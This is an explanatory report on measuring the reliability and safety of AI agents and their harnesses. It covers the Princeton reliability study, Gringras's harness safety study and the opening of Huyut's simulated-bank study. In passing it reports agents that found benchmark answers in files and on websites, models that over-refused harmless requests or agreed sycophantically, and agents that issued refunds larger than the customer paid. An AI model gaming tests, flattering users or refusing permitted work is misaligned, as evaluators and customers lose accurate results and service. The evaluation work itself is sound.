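Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version, run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's instructions, and release risky changes gradually. These measures protect the average user, but a firm whose agents do unusual work, or pause for hours while waiting for approval, still needs its own tests.

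Testing every release is rarely practical. Qwen Code averaged ten releases a week during the study and OpenCode averaged 18, and most coding harnesses update themselves or prompt users to upgrade. Where the vendor allows it, a firm can instead stay on one version and move to a newer one at set intervals, after replaying old cases through both. It should compare token use and tool calls as well as decisions, include cases with realistic pauses, and set the reasoning effort explicitly so that a new default cannot change it. An unchecked run cost $0.41 in Jain's experiment, so the 1,100 runs needed to detect a 3-point loss would cost about $450 per version.

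A record of which harness version was used for each decision is most needed where no person watches the agent work. A programmer may notice that Claude Code has become forgetful and correct it. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that in an automated process, the same drop in quality may not show until several tasks later. By then an expense agent could have paid hundreds of claims, and the firm would need the record to know which to review.

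## Princeton's tests of consistency, robustness and calibration

A firm that replays old cases after an update will usually compare pass rates, but a pass rate alone does not show how reliable an agent is. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured several other properties of 15 models. The researchers, all at Princeton University, took their approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers study how a system fails as well as how often.

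The Princeton researchers divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task under the same conditions. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. They define safety narrowly, as how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

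### How the researchers tested the agents

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the models between March 2024 and May 2026. The models answered the 165 questions in one part of GAIA, the set of research questions that Starace also used. In τ-bench, they also worked as customer-service agents for a simulated airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent can change bookings, cancel flights and issue refunds. An attempt succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

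Each agent was to attempt every task five times under unchanged conditions. The researchers also reworded each request in five ways, made some tool calls fail, and changed the format of the data the tools returned. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence in its work from 0 to 100. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then read the records and flagged any rules the agent had broken.

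The table shows three of the 15 models, with the GAIA score first in each cell. The GAIA scores come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for that test, and the τ-bench scores come from the university's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Scores other than accuracy run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

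| GAIA / τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 12.9% / 20.5% | 33.2% / 60.3% | 62.8% / 79.5% |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.84 / 0.76 | 0.58 / 0.80 | 0.60 / 0.83 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.62 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Robustness to altered formats | 0.94 / 0.94 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 0.92 |
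| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 0.87 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.38 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 0.73 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.73 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Runs without a violation | 0.99 / 0.36 | 1.00 / 0.95 | 0.99 / 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.89 |

The τ-bench scores probably come from three runs per task, not the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 attempts, which is three runs of 26 tasks. Five runs would make 130 attempts, and no whole number of successes out of 130 gives 79.5%. The same is true of the other two models' scores.

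### Repeating the same task

To score how consistently an agent reaches the same outcome, the researchers calculate p, the share of runs that succeed, for each task. They then average this quantity over all tasks:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36 on that task. Three successes give 0.04, and five give 1. A single failure in five runs therefore lowers the task's score by almost two-thirds.

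Two other measures describe the same agent very differently. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With a true success rate of 0.8 and independent attempts:

pass@5 = 1 − 0.2⁵ = 99.97%

pass^5 = 0.8⁵ = 33%

Pass@5 is relevant when something can pick out a good attempt, as Jain's acceptance tests did. For expense claims, pass^5 matters more because it is the chance that five employees who submit the same claim all get the right decision.

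The researchers found that even recent models still produced inconsistent outcomes on repeated runs. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5's score of 0.83 means that 5 of the 26 tasks had mixed results across runs. Its GAIA score of 0.60 means that two runs of the same question ended differently about a quarter of the time, assuming five runs per question. This is roughly twice the rate that Liu and Han found when they reran agents on hard programming tasks.

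These scores probably make agents look more consistent than they are, because a few runs can agree by luck. An agent with a true success rate of 0.8 on every task would score an average of 0.49 with five runs and 0.57 with three, instead of its true score of 0.36. The researchers also turned off the random choice of words where models allowed this, so the remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding differences and server load. They acknowledge that firms may need some randomness to get the best accuracy, which would make agents less consistent in use.

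An agent can also score well on outcome consistency by failing every time. Claude 3 Haiku answered 12.9% of GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 equals the highest of any model. Rabanser and colleagues observe that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a problem in more ways. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because an agent that rarely succeeds has few tasks on which its results can vary.

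One way to correct for this is to compare each agent with a hypothetical one that has the same accuracy but an equal chance of success on every task. On a scale where the hypothetical agent scores 0 and a perfectly repeatable one scores 1, Claude 3 Haiku scores about 0.64 on GAIA and GPT-5.5 about 0.57. The gap between them shrinks from 0.24 to 0.07.

A broken harness can also raise the consistency score. While preparing the final version of the study, the researchers found that a missing software import had made their GAIA harness fail on every task with an Excel file. The agent failed those tasks every time, which counts as perfect consistency under the formula.

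Two further scores compare an agent's actions across runs. Suppose the expense agent reads the receipts, searches the policy, looks up approvals and pays in one run, but looks up approvals first in another and then does the rest in the same order. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so they score 1 for distribution. Turning one sequence into the other takes two edits, a deletion and an insertion, out of four actions, so they score 1 − 2/4 = 0.5 for order. On GAIA, the 15 agents scored 0.71 to 0.90 for distribution and 0.53 to 0.79 for order. An auditor may find varying sequences harder to review even when the payments are correct. But trying different approaches can be useful in open-ended work, and the researchers suggest leaving these scores out for such tasks.

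Resource use also varied between runs. The score for its consistency is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of time, money or tool calls divided by the mean. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on GAIA, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean, so a firm could not budget accurately from a single trial.

### Tool faults, altered formats and casual wording

The robustness scores compare an agent's accuracy under changed conditions with its normal accuracy:

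robustness = changed accuracy ÷ normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8. Because the score is a ratio, it can be high even for an agent that is nearly always wrong. Claude 3 Haiku scored 1.00 for robustness to rewording on τ-bench, though it solved only about a fifth of the tasks.

Most agents handled technical faults better than rephrased requests. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.95 when tools failed, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.62. All 15 scored at least 0.91 when formats changed. Scores for reworded requests ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, with a median of 0.82. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 on these, so newer models may be less sensitive to wording, but losing 9% of correct answers when people write casually is still a practical problem.

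The fault test was milder than it sounds. The researchers' software injects a fault into each tool call with a probability of 0.2, usually a timeout, a server error or a message that the agent has made too many requests. According to the published pseudocode, the same software then retries the call up to three times, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent receives an error only if all three retries fail:

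0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

Only about 2% of calls therefore reach the agent as faults, so an agent that makes ten calls would encounter no faults in about 81% of its runs. The high scores show that agents withstand rare faults, but they are weak evidence of how agents would handle a payment service that stays down for an hour.

The format changes resembled those in an ordinary software update. In τ-bench, a field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and a departure at 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM. GPT-5.5 lost 8% of its accuracy from these changes and none from rewording, the opposite of the general pattern.

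GPT-4o wrote the reworded requests, imitating the typing errors, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users. Rabanser and colleagues describe filters for stray formatting and very short versions, but no check that the requests kept their meaning. In one of their examples, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One reworded version names both France and Paris, which removes two steps of reasoning. Other versions could lose a detail and make the task impossible, so the scores partly measure GPT-4o's paraphrasing.

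The researchers attribute the larger losses on GAIA to the freedom it gives agents. An airline agent has few tools and usually uses the same ones when a request is reworded. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently can run a different web search, and each later step builds on what that search finds. The expense agent is closer to the airline agent, as long as its harness offers few tools and its forms have fixed fields for amounts and dates.

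### Confidence and correctness

An agent's confidence is useful to a firm if it shows which decisions need review. Suppose two expense agents each decide eight of ten claims correctly. Agent A reports 80% confidence in every decision. Agent B reports 95% on the eight it got right and 30% on the two it got wrong.

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. The researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average of these gaps from 1. Agent A scores a perfect 1. Agent B scores 0.90 because its confidence was somewhat too low on correct answers and too high on wrong ones.

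Agent B is nevertheless far more useful, because a firm that reviews its two least confident decisions will find both errors. Discrimination measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. Agent B scores 1, while agent A's ratings are no help in finding its errors.

Calibration improved markedly in recent models, especially Claude models. The paper describes every agent as severely overconfident on τ-bench. That description fits GPT-5.2, which had a calibration score of 0.73, better than GPT-5.5, which scored 0.89. Discrimination improved less evenly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, it rose from 0.57 to 0.72 on τ-bench but fell from 0.80 to 0.76 on GAIA. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2% of the questions correctly but had the lowest discrimination, at 0.57.

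The researchers also checked whether setting aside an agent's least confident answers raises accuracy. On GAIA, most models showed a modest benefit. On τ-bench, most did no better than if answers had been set aside at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 showed a modest benefit. A firm that had staff review the refunds its agent was least confident about could therefore have found few more errors than by random spot checks. GPT-5.5's 0.72 looks more promising, but it is based on only 16 failed attempts.

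For their overall measure of predictability, the researchers use the Brier score:

Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Agent A scores 0.84 and agent B 0.98. The score rewards calibration and discrimination, but it also depends on accuracy. If an agent with accuracy a always reports a as its confidence, it never identifies an error, but it still scores 1 − a(1 − a). An agent like this with GPT-5.5's accuracy on τ-bench would score 0.837, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.844. Its high predictability therefore reflects little more than good accuracy and a reasonable estimate of its own success rate.

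The researchers asked the agent to rate its own confidence because users of commercial models usually cannot inspect a model's internal calculations. They asked only after the agent had finished, when an airline agent, for example, would already have issued a refund. The study did not test whether ratings are equally good before a payment, when a harness would need them to decide what requires approval.

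### Wrong charges and refunds

On τ-bench, GPT-4o checked for actions the customer had not authorised, incorrect amounts, missing identity checks, disclosure of personal data and exceptions granted under pressure. The most common violation was an incorrect amount, such as a refund larger than the customer had paid. A harness can block that error by comparing the refund with the original payment.

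The safety score combines how often violations occur with how severe they are:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 on τ-bench, based on 5 violations in 78 attempts with an average severity of 0.6. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so at least one of the five must have been a 1. Claude 3 Haiku had violations in 50 of 78 attempts. GPT-5.2 had 4, so these data do not show that GPT-5.5 is safer than GPT-5.2.

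The researchers keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their severity scale can also understate serious harm. They instruct GPT-4o to treat exposure of personal data as high severity, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but then give every score from 5.5 to 8 only half the maximum weight. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged, and the researchers list its reliability as a limitation. They plan to add safety measures that people have validated.

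GAIA provides almost no information about safety, because its questions give agents little opportunity to break rules. Every agent avoided violations in at least 98% of its GAIA runs.

### Errors in the answer key

τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but Cuadron and colleagues (2025) found errors in 24 of them, and the Princeton team dropped those from its main results. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench lists the kinds of error. Some expected answers contained the wrong passenger details. Others contradicted the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel. Some tasks were ambiguous, and some required actions on dates that had already passed.

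An agent that follows the policy fails any task whose answer key violates that policy. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 51.6% of the full set (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*) and 67.7% of the corrected set (Princeton University, *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*). It therefore solved only about 34% of the tasks with errors. Removing those tasks raised its calibration score from 0.68 to 0.81, because the faulty key had made justified confidence look like overconfidence.

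A firm that tests an expense agent on old claims faces the same risk. If the accounts department wrongly paid some of those claims, an agent that correctly rejects them will appear inaccurate and overconfident. Staff should therefore review each claim on which the agent and the department disagree before counting it as an agent error.

GAIA had the opposite problem, since agents could find the answers. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, describes three leaks that the team closed. The agent had access to a folder containing a file with the correct answer. Some file paths included the benchmark's name. Agents with web access went to websites hosting copies of the answers, much as Liu and Han's agents looked up published software fixes.

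The team also corrected its formula for outcome consistency after four readers reported a mistake. The earlier version scored a task 0 unless every run had the same result, so the agent that succeeded in four of five runs received 0 instead of 0.36. Consistency scores from the preprint are not comparable with the final ones.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The main conclusion of Rabanser and colleagues is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability, especially on GAIA. Their overall score is a simple average:

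reliability = (consistency + predictability + robustness) ÷ 3

Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy rose from 16.7% for Claude 3 Haiku to 71.1% for GPT-5.5, and reliability rose from 0.69 to 0.84. The two gains are hard to compare directly because reliability started much closer to its maximum. Accuracy closed 65% of its gap to a perfect score and reliability closed 48%, so reliability still lagged, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

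The components of the average also changed by very different amounts. Consistency was 0.72 for both models. Robustness had little room to improve, since Claude 3 Haiku already scored 0.92. Predictability rose from 0.43 to 0.82 and accounts for nearly all of the increase in the overall score. The evidence that consistency has not improved is therefore much stronger than the evidence that reliability in general has plateaued.

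Different weights would change the ranking of agents. Two agents on the dashboard have similar accuracy, 50.3% and 52.8%. The first has the higher overall reliability, 0.80 against 0.73, but its outcome consistency is only 0.55, against the other's 0.73. A firm that must treat identical claims alike might well prefer the agent with the lower overall score. A high overall score also doesn't mean that an agent is useful. Two agents both had an overall score of 0.82 on GAIA, although one answered 76.2% of the questions correctly and the other 25.7%. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures and weights is subjective and advise firms to look at the individual scores that matter for their work.

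Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy as long as agents make mistakes. They are answering the objection that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept this for an agent that is always right, since it is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully report complete confidence, but reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. Two agents with the same accuracy can still differ in how predictable their failures are, like the two expense agents that were each right 90% of the time. They add that an agent can be accurate on a benchmark and still fail when the wording changes.

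The consistency formula partly supports both views. An agent with 80% accuracy can have a true outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to consistency. At 99% accuracy, consistency cannot be lower than 0.96. The objection is therefore largely correct about consistency for a narrow task that a model almost always gets right, such as Luu's Zstd test with GPT-6 Astra. It does not apply to robustness or safety, because an agent that is right 99% of the time on clean test cases may do worse on messy ones, and its remaining errors may be serious.

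The study also cannot separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because it used only one harness for each benchmark. Starace's results on GAIA suggest that other harnesses could produce different scores. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue for a stricter standard in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They say that calling a system reliable requires a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will work in, and evidence for the exact configuration in use. The Princeton team agrees that engineers traditionally define reliability this way, but says that an agent that can meet any web page or request has no fixed set of conditions to test. A firm with one narrow task can meet the standard more easily, because it can define failure as a wrong payment or a broken rule and use last year's claims to see what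 kinds of cases to expect. Pan and colleagues would also count it as a success when an agent that lacks information refers the case to a person, but neither GAIA nor τ-bench gives general credit for this.

The dashboard covers the same 15 models as the paper, of which the newest is Gemini 3.5 Flash from May 2026. It cannot show whether consistency has improved since then, because it has no results for later models such as GPT-6 Sol, which built Jain's web service correctly in all 20 attempts. A firm with a newer model can run the main tests on its own cases by repeating each case unchanged, rewording it, making tools fail and asking for a confidence rating before each payment.

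## Safety scores of six models with and without a harness

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three harnesses to test whether a harness changes how often a model gives an unsafe answer. The Princeton results cannot show this because the team ran each benchmark in a single harness. Gringras registered his hypotheses and main analysis before he collected the data, as researchers do for clinical trials.

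He first published results in March 2026 and revised them in October. The October version covers 60,112 scored answers and excludes 2,696 others, most of them because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered the sycophancy questions meant for Gemini 3 Pro. The figures below come from the October version unless otherwise noted.

### The questions and the three harnesses

The 2,617 questions come from four test sets. BBQ tests for bias about social groups. Half of its questions give too little information to answer, and the safe response is to say so. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions. The sycophancy questions describe a person with strong views and then ask for an opinion. A safe answer does not simply agree with that person. These three sets are multiple-choice, so a program can score them. The fourth set combines XSTest and OR-Bench, which mix harmful requests with harmless ones that sound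 dangerous. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether the tested model refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones.

In the direct condition, the model answered in a single call. The ReAct harness, named after the 2022 paper, allowed up to five passes with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search of the question's own text, but it called the model again only if the model had used a tool. Only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with step records contained a tool call, so about three-quarters amounted to a single call with extra instructions.

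In the multi-agent harness, the model wrote an answer, and a second call to the same model acted as a critic, checking the answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false statements. The model could then revise its answer once.

Map-reduce splits a question into sub-questions, answers each in a separate model call, and merges the answers in a final call. Splitting can itself have safety benefits. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) proposed it to make a model's written reasoning more accurately reflect how it reached its answer, so that people could check it.

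None of these harnesses lets the model change anything outside the conversation, so all three would fail de Macedo's second question. They resemble only the parts of a harness that build the model's input and review its output.

### What the pooled rates combine

Averaged over all the questions, 75.9% of answers were safe in the direct condition, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Map-reduce's average was 7.3 percentage points lower than the direct condition's, or about one extra failure for every 14 questions. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences of less than 2 percentage points as too small to matter, and the averages for ReAct and the critic were both within 2 points of the direct condition's.

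The table shows the direct safety rate on each test and the change in points with each harness.

| Test | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |

The critic's average effect is close to zero only because a large loss on BBQ offsets gains elsewhere. On the BBQ questions with too little information, the models gave the safe "unknown" answer 98.6% of the time with the critic and 96.8% without it, so the loss does not mean they became more biased. Since those questions make up half the test, accuracy on the other half must have fallen by about 17 points. The critic apparently made the models less likely to name a person even when the text said who it was.

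A further experiment supports this explanation. Gringras ran BBQ questions through a chain of four calls and changed only the wording of the instructions. The most forceful instructions to look for bias lowered the scores of all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral Large 2. On questions with a clear answer, the share of "unknown" replies rose from 9.4% to 31.6%. On TruthfulQA, forceful instructions to look for misconceptions raised all six scores. Wording does not explain every change, because Llama 4 gained 10 points on TruthfulQA even with neutral instructions. A firm that tells a reviewing model to search hard for fraud in expense claims should check how many valid claims it rejects.

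The gain from map-reduce on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation, because three-quarters of those prompts should be answered and a model that refuses less often will usually score higher. Under map-reduce, GPT-5.2's over-refusal rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%, but Llama 4's refusal rate on harmful requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%. A single score for both kinds of request can hide the drop in correct refusals.

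### One question through map-reduce

The example below shows how splitting a question can lead to a worse answer. Its answer options come from Gringras's paper, but the question and the replies are invented.

*Robert and Margaret are trainee engineers who took the same maths test. Who struggled with it? (A) Robert (B) Not answerable (C) Margaret*

The correct answer is B, because the text doesn't give the results.

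| Call | What the model sees | What it might write |
|---|---|---|
| Split | The full question and its options | "How did each trainee do?" and "Who is more likely to struggle with maths, Robert or Margaret?" |
| Worker 1 | Only the first sub-question | "I have no information about their results." |
| Worker 2 | Only the second sub-question | "Probably Margaret." |
| Merge | The full question, its options and both replies | "C" |

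The second worker's prompt doesn't list "not answerable" as an option, and its sub-question encourages a guess. The final call includes the options again, but it also includes a reply that names Margaret. The model could still ignore that reply and avoid the error.

Gringras traced the prompts that the workers received and found option labels in only 8 of 423. Some models scored much worse as a result. DeepSeek V3.2's share of biased answers to BBQ questions with too little information rose from 2.7% to 28.9%, and its TruthfulQA score fell by 37.8 points.

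The workers also don't receive the rest of the question unless the splitting call copies it. In a small comparison on 50 BBQ questions, DeepSeek's score fell 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce harness. It fell 4 points in a map-reduce chain built with LangChain, a kit for building agents, where every worker also received the original question. The two chains may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that splitting lowers scores much less when each worker has the full question.

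The same thing could happen to an expense claim. If the harness sends one worker the question of whether €190 is a reasonable price for a hotel room, but not the €180 limit, the worker may correctly answer yes. The final call would then have to detect that this answer doesn't settle whether the firm should pay.

### Restoring the answer options

To test whether the missing options caused the losses, Gringras added those options to every worker's prompt, with an instruction to consider them. The March version reports the results on samples of TruthfulQA and BBQ questions.

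| Safe answers | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 89% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.5% | 61.5% | 74.5% | 73% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 45.9% | 65.5% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.2% | 67.7% | 73.5% | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 74.3% | 69.3% | 66.0% | None |

For four models, this small change recovered between 40% and 89% of the loss. The rest of the loss probably comes from other information the workers lacked, or from splitting the reasoning itself. Llama 4 did slightly worse with the options than without them. Because the change also added an instruction, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the options. In the October version, Gringras advises developers to keep the options when they split a task, but to check the benefit on matched questions and runs.

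### Answer format as a confounder

Because of the missing options, Gringras tested how much a safety score depends on answer format alone. He gave five models 220 questions in two forms, multiple choice and open-ended.

| Test | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
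| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Safety scores were about 5 to 20 points higher when the models answered in their own words than when they answered multiple-choice questions. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored best in the multiple-choice format, but Opus 4.6 scored best in the open-ended format because it gained 32.9 points from the change and GPT-5.2 gained only 2.9.

Part of these differences may come from the scoring. A program read the multiple-choice answers, while a model judged the open-ended ones and may have been more lenient. Gringras initially argued that a lenient judge would have raised the scores on AI facts and MMLU as well. He now accepts that this does not rule out the explanation, since each test had its own grading instructions and the judge could err more on some than on others. The BBQ difference also fell from 16.2 points in the March version to 4.8 in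 the October version.

When the question format changes along with the harness, either one could cause a difference in safety scores. Suppose a vendor reports that a model gave 34% safe answers on multiple-choice sycophancy questions, and a firm's own agent scores 53% on an open-ended version. The firm might credit its harness with an improvement that came entirely from the format. To measure the harness's effect, the firm has to ask the same questions in the same format and score them the same way, with and without the harness.

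In his blog post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026), Gringras concluded that the map-reduce result "was actually a format finding". His evidence does not fully support this. Open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, while map-reduce lowered them, so the switch to open-ended answers alone cannot explain the losses. A better explanation is the mismatch in the worked example, where the workers answer without seeing the options but the final call must still choose one.

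He had also reported that map-reduce made almost no difference when the format stayed the same. But every call in that experiment received the full question, so it did not test the effect of splitting. He acknowledges this in the October version and says that the format tests cannot show how much of the loss they explain.

### Opposite effects on sycophancy

On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce changed the average by less than half a point, but the results for individual models were very different. The table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the person.

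| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 47.2% | 50.2% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 45.5% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 41.4% | 37.0% | 30.4% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 30.0% | 31.8% | 33.4% |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 10.8% | 15.6% | 29.8% |

Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8 on the same 500 questions. Opus was the most resistant of the five models when called directly but only third under map-reduce, well behind GPT-5.2. A firm that chose Opus for its direct score would have lost that advantage by running it in this harness.

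Lost information can help here, and may explain part of this too. If the splitting call leaves out the person's political views, the workers can't adjust their answers to match them. Gringras searched the sub-questions for mentions of the person's politics, values or stated opinions, and found them in 50.4% of Opus's sets of sub-questions and 25.8% of Llama's. Llama resisted 35.8% of the time when these mentions were absent, but only 12.4% when they were present, which is close to its direct score. Opus resisted 46.0% of the time when they were absent and 18.7% when they were present.

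This analysis was not part of the registered plan, and it compares different questions. Questions that are hard to split without mentioning politics may also be the ones most likely to make a model agree. The final call includes the person's description in any case. The pattern therefore suggests a plausible explanation, which a controlled test could confirm by removing or keeping the description.

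### Why 0.5% of the variance can still matter

Gringras calculates that the choice of harness accounts for only 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of test. The harness figure is small mostly because he split the variance of individual answers, each of which is either safe or unsafe. Most of that variance comes from differences between questions, which no choice of harness removes. The figure can therefore be this small despite drops of 17 or 38 points.

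Suppose a harness lowers the share of safe answers from 80% to 70%. The overall rate is 75%, so the variance of individual answers is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. Each condition is 5 points from the overall rate, so the harness contributes 0.05² = 0.0025, or 1.3% of that variance. By this measure, a harness that makes failures 50% more common would look negligible.

The figure is smaller still in Gringras's data because three of the four conditions have almost the same average, and because gains on one test or model cancel losses on another. The variance split used earlier to compare harness studies uses average scores instead of single answers. In that split, for the five models with results on all four tests, the model accounts for about 53% of the variance, the harness for 29%, and interaction and chance for 18%. The 0.5% and the 29% describe the same experiment, so readers need to know what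 was split to interpret either one.

The relevant figure for a firm is the harness's effect on its own model and task. Compared with its direct score, DeepSeek's TruthfulQA score was 9.7 points higher with the critic and 37.8 points lower with map-reduce, a range of 47.5 points. Gemini 3 Pro's average varied by only about 3 points across all four conditions.

Harness design can have larger effects when someone optimises it. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) used an evolutionary search that repeatedly modified multi-agent harnesses and kept the better ones. Harnesses selected for safety improved performance on safety benchmarks by 79.4% on average without losing capability. A search for weak designs found harnesses that became less safe as they became more capable. Gringras's three harnesses are closer than these optimised ones to what a developer might build by default.

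### What the study can support

The study is strong evidence that this map-reduce harness lowered scores on TruthfulQA and BBQ. The overall loss appeared in all 18 versions of the main analysis, which differed in the tests and models they included and in how they treated unreadable answers. Under map-reduce, 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers contained no readable choice, and Gringras counted them as unsafe. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on the multiple-choice tests from 14.7 points to 10.7.

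Gringras built most of the test software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models he tested. Small decisions about prompts or how to read an answer could have suited Opus better than the others. Leaving Opus out reduces the average loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points, still far more than chance would explain. The small losses with ReAct and the critic are no longer statistically significant without Opus. An earlier Claude model also wrote the sycophancy questions. These conflicts matter most for comparisons between Opus and other models, and Gringras asks for a replication using software built with a different model.

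The near-zero average for ReAct is weak evidence about working agents, since most runs used no tools and none could reach outside systems. An agent that searches the web can encounter misleading or malicious text, and one that issues refunds can cause losses that a multiple-choice test does not measure. A model that picks the safe answer may still take an unsafe action, so a firm also needs tests that count violations in the actions an agent takes.

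The study's most transferable lesson for such tests is to read what each model call receives. In Gringras's trial of three commercial kits for building agents, his software left the answer options out of the BBQ prompts. The models therefore never chose "unknown", which looked like a dramatic rise in bias. He found the mistake only by reading the exact text sent to the models.

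## Compliance with conduct rules in a simulated bank

In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) gave four models the tools of a simulated retail bank, ran each model in five harnesses and counted how often the agents broke the bank's rules. These agents could take actions, while Gringras's harnesses only allowed models to answer questions. Huyut, who works for a Turkish bank, registered his hypotheses and tests before he collected any data.

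### The bank, its manual and the scoring

The simulated bank is a program in which the date is always 26 October 2026. An agent has six tools that look up information and thirteen that make changes, such as transferring money, refunding a fee or blocking a card. The changes always succeed, so a forbidden transfer goes through if the agent orders it. A real bank's systems would stop some forbidden actions. The experiment therefore measures what agents do when nothing behind the harness can stop a mistake.

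The rules are in a 1,746-word manual and fall into eleven families, most of which paraphrase EU law. For example, customers may withdraw from a consumer loan within 14 days. The bank must refund unauthorised payments unless the customer reports them more than 13 months later, and nobody may tell a customer about a money-laundering report. Some rules are stricter than the law, so a breach of the manual is not always illegal. When a complex investment may not suit a customer, the manual requires a refusal, while EU law requires only a warning.

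Huyut wrote 39 situations, many of which differ from one another in a single fact, such as the date of a loan. Each situation has two wordings, and each wording appears with and without pressure from an impatient customer, which makes 156 cases. In each episode, one agent handles one case. Running every case with four models and five harnesses gives 3,120 episodes.

A program scored every episode from the action log and the agent's messages, with no model as judge. An episode counted as a violation if the agent took a forbidden action or sent forbidden content, and as an over-refusal if the agent failed to do something the manual required, such as processing a permitted withdrawal. All other episodes counted as correct.

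The first version of the test was too easy, with at least 97.3% of cases correct in every harness. Huyut lengthened the manual, replaced day counts with calendar dates and added a second message from the customer. He documented these changes before the main experiment, although the pilot results had prompted them.

### Five harnesses

| Harness | What the model receives | How it acts |
|---|---|---|
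| Pipeline | The manual and the results of all relevant look-ups, which the harness runs in advance | Returns one structured reply with a list of actions and a message |
| Tool loop | The manual | Calls one tool at a time, for up to twenty steps |
| Search | No manual, but a tool that returns the two sections that best match a query | As in the tool loop |
| Long history | The manual and 80 harmless entries about the customer | As in the tool loop |
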